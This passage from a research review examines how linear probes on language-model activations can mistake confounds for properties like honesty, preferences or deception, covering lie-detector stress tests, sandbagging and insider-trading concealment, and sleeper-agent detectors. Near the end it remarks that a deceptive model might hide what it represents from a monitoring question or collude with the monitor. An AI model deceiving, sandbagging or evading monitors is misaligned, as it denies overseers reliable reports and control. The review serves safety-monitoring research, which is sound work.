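That explanation is hard to reconcile with the success on MMLU, where the questions were entirely different. According to the study's limitations section, the original computing environment was lost, and the variants in the paraphrase test may have had different finetuning settings from those in the main experiment. If the probes were trained on the original variants and tested on activations from new ones, the fingerprint would have changed, and a probe that had learned the old fingerprint would fail regardless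 of the wording. Testing the original questions on the new variants would show whether the wording or the variants caused the drop.

The steering experiment does not settle the question either. It had no random-direction control, and it added vectors up to twice as long as a typical activation vector, which often made the models repeat words or short strings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers scored as incorrect rose from 53% to about 80% when the vector pointed towards dishonesty, and also when it pointed away from dishonesty at half the maximum strength. Damage to the output would explain this better than a change in honesty.

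A researcher could separate honesty from the fingerprint by finetuning several honest and several dishonest variants, then training the probe on some and testing it on the others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) raises the same issue for probes that identify which of five secret concepts a model learned during finetuning. Each concept had four finetuned models, but activations from every model appeared in both the training and test data. The paper therefore notes that the probes' high accuracy may partly reflect signatures of individual models. Testing on models left out of the probes' training data would remove this advantage.

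An unmodified model's activations also predicted Zolfaghari's labels better than chance, so the two conditions must have differed in their texts as well as in the model variant. A simpler test would be to run correct and incorrect answers through both variants and check whether the probe's predictions change with the text or with the variant.

### Lie detectors and their training data

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts that early probes for true statements failed on negated ones, which suggested that the probes had learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

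von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such correlations in more recent probes. They asked Llama-3.3-70B factual questions, first as a normal assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In these data, the system prompt (the opening instructions that set the model's role) reveals whether the answer is true. They therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that only the answers differed.

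In another test, the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, the prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, with "(13)" and "[11]" as the two answers. A probe that tracks compliance rather than truth will score below 0.5.

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
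| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New training data by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The fourth row uses the same method as Anthropic's sleeper-agent detector, which worked almost perfectly on the models it was designed for. The second and third probes seemed to work well, but their scores fell below chance when both answers had the same prompt.

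Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe with added examples in which the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. The true answer then disobeyed the prompt and was unlikely, so the probe could not rely on compliance or likelihood to identify truth. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data for that test. Its score of 0.976 with the same character prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

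A probe that passes tests for known confounds may still be affected by others. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on compliance and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### Changing the property without changing the task

A more direct way to separate a property from its correlates is to change the property while keeping the rest of the input as similar as possible. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this for language models' preferences between tasks in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and recorded which task the model chose. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, so that the more task A's utility exceeds task B's, the more likely the model is to choose A. They then trained a linear probe to predict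 a task's utility from the model's activations for that task alone.

On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utility was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. But the probe might only have detected the type of task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, explains that a model may represent a task as a maths problem and also tend to prefer maths. A probe could then predict preferences by recognising maths, without any representation of the preference itself.

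One check is to leave a whole topic out of training. Doing this lowered the correlation only to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. Another is to compare the probe with one trained on a separate text encoder, which represents the content of the task but not the model's preferences. The choice of encoder matters a lot. The earlier report used a small one, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on unseen topics. A reader objected that this baseline was unfair, and a much larger encoder then did almost as well as the version of Gemma without instruction training, which had reached 0.63. The later paper uses the larger encoder, and the probes on both language models still did better.

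The main test used prompts to change the model's preferences. For example, "You hate cheese" makes the model less likely to choose tasks about cheese. If the probe only recognises the subject of a task, its score should not follow this change. But changes in its scores correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices on the targeted tasks.

A probe might still respond to positive or negative words near the word "cheese", so the researchers also set preferences against each other. For example, a prompt could express a love of cheese and a dislike of maths, followed by a maths problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that it expressed dislike of a subject instead of interest in it. Out of 50 tasks, the task on that subject had the largest difference in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma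 and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

The researchers also gave Gemma the persona of a sadist who enjoys harmful tasks. Under the default persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than matched harmless ones. Under the sadistic persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe on the text encoder scored harmful tasks lower under both personas, by 3.23 and 1.01 points. This is good evidence that the Gemma probe does more than recognise harmful content. But the reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when they measured activations after the model's response. In the other conditions, the difference shrank towards zero without changing sign.

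Steering gave much clearer results here than in the study of reasoning types. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. In Gemma, this changed the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%, using vectors at most 6% as long as the average activation vector. Because the vectors were so small, general damage to the output is an unlikely explanation. Random directions of the same length had no effect, which rules out an effect of size alone. Steering also made the sadistic persona choose harmless tasks, so the direction does not simply make the model follow its persona.

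The evidence is weaker for other models and for personas created by finetuning. Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, and a probe trained on Qwen's default persona did not transfer to a version finetuned to be sadistic. Even for Gemma, the results depend on the details of the probe. The correlation between the probe's predictions for the sadistic persona and that persona's actual preferences was −0.16 in the earlier report and 0.24 in the later paper, which used a different probe and set of tasks. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not excluded every explanation based on instruction following or on how much a prompt draws attention to a task. Still, these tests are much more informative than held-out accuracy, because a probe that only recognised types of task would have failed most of them.

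### Choosing directions that transfer

Researchers cannot always create examples that separate a property from its confounds, especially when they don't know what the confounds are. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to keep probes from relying on confounds by restricting the directions they could use. They trained the probes on 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses from short role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a chance to lie. They then tested the probes on three other kinds of deception: concealing insider trading in a report, denying it when asked, and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a task).

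They used PCA to find the 100 directions of greatest variance in the activations, called components, and compared several ways of choosing a smaller set:

1. A greedy search added one component at a time. At each step it trained probes on the role-playing data and kept the component that most improved AUROC on the new kind of deception. The search used labelled examples of that deception, but the final test used different ones.
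2. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read the eight role-playing examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast between them and rated how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest rating, 6 out of 10, in two separate runs.

The table gives the AUROC for two of the new kinds of deception. The first three probes learned their weights from the role-playing data.

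| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new kind of deception | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third kind, denying insider trading, was less informative because the original probe already scored 0.874 and most methods did about equally well.

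The greedy search used only about 8 to 15 components. Its results show that a probe built from role-playing data can work on other kinds of deception if it uses the right directions. But the search needs labels for the new kind of deception, so it gives an upper limit rather than a usable method. GPT-5-mini, which didn't need those labels, closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search for the insider trading report, but only 25% for sandbagging.

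Using fewer dimensions can help a probe with only 231 training examples, but that does not seem to explain the improvement, since the 19 components with the most variance did much worse than the ones GPT-5-mini chose. Using the components with the largest weights in the role-playing probe transferred only about as well as using all the activations. The directions that best separated the training examples were therefore mostly not the ones that generalised.

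Yoo and Skapars suggest that the useful components represent deception more abstractly. For both the insider trading report and sandbagging, the search selected a component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, which could plausibly matter in many kinds of deception. But for both, it also selected a component that contrasted the language of medical leave and project updates, and GPT-5-mini rated it only 3 out of 10. A description based on a few examples may miss what a component contributes, and some components may help for reasons unrelated to deception. The experiments used one model and one training dataset. They also did not compare the selected components with randomly chosen sets of 19, which would show how much of the gain depends on the language model's ratings.

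## Separation obtained without the labels

A new prompt can change a model's activations without using any example's label. If a probe then becomes more accurate on held-out examples, the added separation comes from how the model processes the text, not from the labels. This is stronger evidence of saliency than a gain from a representation built with the labels, but it may show only what the model can work out when prompted.

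### Prompted probing

The clearest example is Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing. They add a yes-or-no question after each passage, and the probe reads the last token's activations just before the model answers. An unprompted probe also reads the last token, but no question follows the passage.

For harassment and violence, Tillman and Mossing had 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. For sentiment, they used about 10,000 film reviews. To study factual errors, they asked the model hard questions from the SimpleQA benchmark and used 10,000 of its answers, half of them correct. The test sets were:

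| Task | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 149 | 373 |
| Violence | 222 | 300 |
| Factual errors | 1,013 | 1,017 |
| Sentiment | 871 | 835 |

The factual-error task may not measure whether a probe can detect errors in an answer. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. The label therefore depends only on the question, so a probe can succeed by recognising the kinds of question the model gets wrong, without checking the answer.

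A layer about three quarters of the way through the model worked best, both with and without the question, so they used it in all other experiments. They describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have chosen this layer by its test scores. But that would have inflated the scores of both kinds of probe, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them.

They also compared prompted probes with two other methods. The first needed no question and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here 64 out of about half a million for each token. They took each feature's highest value across all the tokens in a passage, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the classes in the training data, and trained a logistic regression on those. The second method needed no training examples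 and ranked passages by how much the model favoured "Yes" over "No" in its own answer.

Prompted probes outperformed unprompted ones by the widest margin when there were few training examples. With many examples, the autoencoder probes did about as well as the prompted ones. The model's own answer was a strong baseline, but every kind of probe could beat it given enough training data. On factual errors, all the probes did much better than the model's answer, which may be partly because a trained probe can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong.

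Tillman and Mossing also trained probes for harassment and violence on English passages and tested them on other languages. In a similar experiment, they trained probes on one format, either single messages or multi-turn conversations, and tested them on the other. For a given accuracy on familiar data, prompted probes did at least as well on unfamiliar data as unprompted ones in all four comparisons, while autoencoder probes did worse than unprompted ones in two. The advantage of prompting was clearer across languages than across formats. These results make it less likely that the prompted probes relied on English vocabulary, but they don't rule out a confound that exists in every language.

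A second classifier that received both the prompted probe's score and the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" did about as well as the better of the two alone. The model's later layers compute the answer partly from the activations that the probe reads, so the score and the preference probably contain much of the same information. On some tasks, a prompted probe may mostly be reading the model's answer shortly before the model gives it.

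### Why the labels cannot explain the gain

The activations are a function g(x, q) of the passage x and the question q. Since q is the same for every passage, the activations depend only on x, and the researcher can compute them for a new passage without knowing its label. The labels could still have influenced the wording of the question, but Tillman and Mossing report that they put little effort into improving their prompts.

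A real gain also requires the model to process the question and the passage together. If the question simply added the same vector to every passage's activations, both class means would move by the same amount and the separation would not change. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) tested this with the language model BERT in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*. They ran the prompt and the comments, some toxic and some harmless, through the model separately, then averaged the two sets of activations. The probe scored 60.47 on the comments alone and between 60.47 and 60.49 with any of the prompts.

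Tillman and Mossing compared a relevant question with no question, not with an irrelevant one, so their result does not show that the question's meaning caused the gain. They also changed the formatting of the passages, and some of the gain could come from the new format or from reading a different token.

In their main experiments, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy did include irrelevant prompts. They used five prompts for each of four tasks and five lists of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?" They trained linear probes on the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On toxic comments and film reviews, BERT's probes generally improved with any prompt, even random words, though relevant prompts helped more. GPT-2's probes got worse with every kind of prompt. On news topics, relevant prompts did not significantly improve BERT's probes. Across tasks and models, relevance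 did not reliably predict whether a prompt would help.

These models are much smaller than GPT-4o and were not trained to follow instructions, and most of the probes used an average over many tokens. As Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy acknowledge, their findings may not apply to large instruction-tuned models. But the results show that adding a relevant question doesn't always improve a probe, and that when a prompt does improve on having no prompt, its relevance can explain little of the gain. An irrelevant question of similar length would have been a useful control for the larger model too.

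### Whether the question creates the saliency

The main objection to prompted probing is that the question itself may create the saliency. Suppose the question is whether a passage contains an even number of letters. A model that can count letters will have different activations for "yes" and "no" by the time it is ready to answer, and a probe will detect the difference. That does not mean the model represents the parity of every text it reads.

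The question in a prompt changes which properties a model separates. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images with different questions. For example, they asked about either the topic or the emotion of 1,920 short stories, and they asked either whether there were people in 1,000 photographs or how many there were. In the later layers, inputs formed clearer groups by the attribute in the question, so the stories were better separated by emotion when the question was about emotion than when it was about topic.

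However, a question placed after a passage cannot change the passage's activations, because in a model like GPT-4o each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Tillman and Mossing put their questions at the end partly so that the model could process a passage once and reuse the result for every question. When they also mentioned the task before the passage, so that the passage's activations could depend on it, the probes improved only slightly. Most of the gain must therefore come from information that the model had already extracted from the passage and then combined or processed further at the question's tokens.

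Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, found something similar even when the instruction came first. They used synthetic sentences with separate labels for sentiment, topic and intent, and measured class separation by manifold capacity. An instruction to classify sentiment raised the capacity for sentiment at the last token, starting at about the eighth layer, but barely changed it at the tokens of the sentence itself.

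This still leaves open whether the property was linearly decodable before the question. The autoencoder results suggest that it often was, because probes that used features from all the tokens of an unprompted passage did about as well as prompted probes when they had enough training data. An unprompted last-token probe may do worse mainly because information about the property is spread over earlier tokens.

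Cheng and Kriegeskorte found similar evidence. They tried to predict each input's activations under a new question from its activations under another question, using the same function for all inputs. A constant shift explained most of the change in the activations but did not change the separation between groups. On held-out inputs, an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) nearly reproduced the separation found under the new question. A non-linear function did somewhat better.

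If the change were exactly an invertible affine map, the best linear probe would be equally accurate under both questions, because such a map leaves the Mahalanobis distance D unchanged. The new question could make the attribute more prominent, but not more decodable. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's measures of separation use distances in all directions, so they are closer to measures of prominence. An affine change would also help explain why prompted probing is most useful with few examples, since a regularised probe gains most then from a larger distance between the class means at the same D. This explanation is tentative because the affine map was only an approximation and the comparisons were between two questions about the input, not between a question and no question.

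Tillman and Mossing give some direct evidence that the property is prominent once the model has read the question. They used PCA to find the direction in which the prompted activations varied most, and used labels only to decide which end meant "yes". When training examples were scarce, this sometimes did about as well as a prompted probe. They applied PCA only to prompted activations, so the result doesn't show how prominent the property was before the model read the question.

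For harder tasks, a clear question seems to do more than make existing information more prominent. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared bare prompts with prompts that explained the task and listed the possible labels. It used non-linear probes at every layer, so its results show what information is available, not whether it is linearly decodable. With either kind of prompt, the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles were highly decodable from the middle layers onwards. Clear instructions helped when the task was to distinguish seven emotions. On multiple-choice questions, bare prompts reduced probe accuracy by about 10% on average, even though they already included the answer options. A model may compute the answer to an exam question only if the prompt makes the task clear, whereas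 it can represent the sentiment of a review without being asked.

The objection is therefore stronger for some properties than for others. For violence or sentiment, a gain from prompting probably reflects information the model had already represented. For a property that takes several steps to work out, the gain may show only that the model can work it out when asked. Tillman and Mossing leave open whether prompted and unprompted probes rely on the same representations. This matters for safety monitoring, because a deceptive model might respond to a monitoring question by concealing what it would otherwise represent. They warn that the question could also trigger collusion between the monitor and the model it monitors, a risk that an unprompted probe avoids.

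### Separability and alignment in in-context learning

A model can separate two classes well and still give wrong answers. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning*. In-context learning means that the prompt contains solved examples, called demonstrations. A prompt might list several film reviews, each labelled "Sentiment: positive" or "Sentiment: negative", and end with a new review followed by "Sentiment:".

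To choose its next token, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The score is a weighted sum of the final activations h, with different weights for each token. Let E_A and E_B be the weights for the two label words. For any direction u of length 1, let S(u) be the share of inputs that u classifies correctly when uᵀh ≥ 0 means A and uᵀh < 0 means B. Let S* be the largest value of S(u) over all directions. Yang and colleagues prove that

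accuracy ≤ S*

The proof is short:

1. Suppose first that the model can only output A or B. It chooses A when E_Aᵀh ≥ E_Bᵀh, which is the same as (E_A − E_B)ᵀh ≥ 0.
2. Its accuracy is therefore S(u) for the direction of E_A − E_B, and S(u) is at most S* for every direction.
3. If the model can output any token, it may also choose one that is neither A nor B. That answer is always wrong, so accuracy can only fall.

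Accuracy equals S* if the model always scores one of the two labels above every other token and if E_A − E_B points in the best direction for separating the classes. Yang and colleagues call these conditions output alignment and directional alignment.

A linear probe with the score h₁ − h₂ perfectly separates the six training statements in the first section, so S* is 100%. But if the model's output direction is the first axis, its accuracy is 50%, because h₁ is never negative in these statements and the model classifies all six as true. If a new prompt changed the first activation to h₁ − h₂ and left the second unchanged, the model would classify all six correctly, while S* would stay at 100%.

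S* is hard to compute exactly, so Yang and colleagues estimated it by training a logistic regression on half of the inputs and testing it on the other half. They measured directional alignment in several ways, such as the gap between the class means along E_A − E_B relative to the spread within each class. The main results are for Llama2-70B, averaged over six text classification datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt. Separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment stayed low at first and rose sharply in later layers. Six other models showed similar patterns. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) found the same order on three datasets, with separability peaking in the early to middle layers and alignment improving only in the final ones.

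Without demonstrations, the model's accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points, but separability fell only slightly. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 also hardly changed separability, but it improved alignment and accuracy. The demonstrations therefore mainly helped the model express a distinction that its activations already contained. These results do not show whether a question creates saliency, because even the prompts without demonstrations usually included a hint about the task, such as the word "Sentiment:" at the end.

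The researchers also switched off some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came next, which in these prompts is the label of a demonstration. Switching off the 10% of heads that did this most strongly reduced accuracy from 80.6% to 2.5% but left separability largely intact. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced accuracy only to 79.1%. A probe can work well on a model that almost never gives the right answer, so high separability is poor evidence that the model uses the distinction to produce its output. Separability fell when they instead switched off heads that attend to the previous token, and accuracy dropped to 33.1%.

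Kirsanov and colleagues also found that accuracy could vary widely with little change in separability. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples were in the prompt, but manifold capacity in the final layer hardly changed. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they found that demonstrations clearly increased separability compared with an instruction alone. The two studies may disagree because they used different measures, since probe accuracy changes little once the classes are well separated, but capacity can continue to rise.

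Adding demonstrations of one task also lowered the capacity for the other tasks in the final layers. For instance, sentiment demonstrations made topics harder to separate there. This resembles the trade-off in networks trained on a fixed set of classes, except that the model's weights stay the same and a different prompt can reverse the effect.

### Prompts that differ between classes

All of this evidence depends on using prompts that do not vary with the label. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) show how easily a probe can detect what kind of system prompt a model received. They combined 100 queries with 19 system prompts from five categories, such as personas, safety rules and output formats. They then subtracted the activations for each query without a system prompt from its activations with one. Linear probes identified the category with a mean accuracy of 97.8%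 across 14 models, compared with 21% for chance. Accuracy was at least 85% at every layer. The probes could also detect safety instructions, although these barely changed the overall geometry of the activations.

The probes may have recognised individual prompts rather than general categories, since each prompt occurred with 100 different queries and could appear in both training and test data. Subtracting the activations recorded without a system prompt also made the task easier than it would be for an ordinary probe. But probes trained on a few fixed templates could recognise individual templates in the same way.

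Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of violent and harmless passages, and one wording of the question appears with 70% of the violent ones but only 30% of the harmless ones. A probe that detects only the wording will be 70% accurate on held-out passages. If each class has its own wording, the probe can reach 100% without any information about violence. This can happen by accident when the two classes come from datasets with different templates. Using the same wording for every passage, or running every passage with every wording, prevents it.

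Demonstrations need similar care because they contain labels. They should come from the training data, and their labels should not reveal the label of the test input. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues chose demonstrations that resembled the test input. Similar texts often have the same label, so some of a probe's accuracy could come from the demonstrations' labels. Their other experiments avoided this problem by selecting demonstrations at random.
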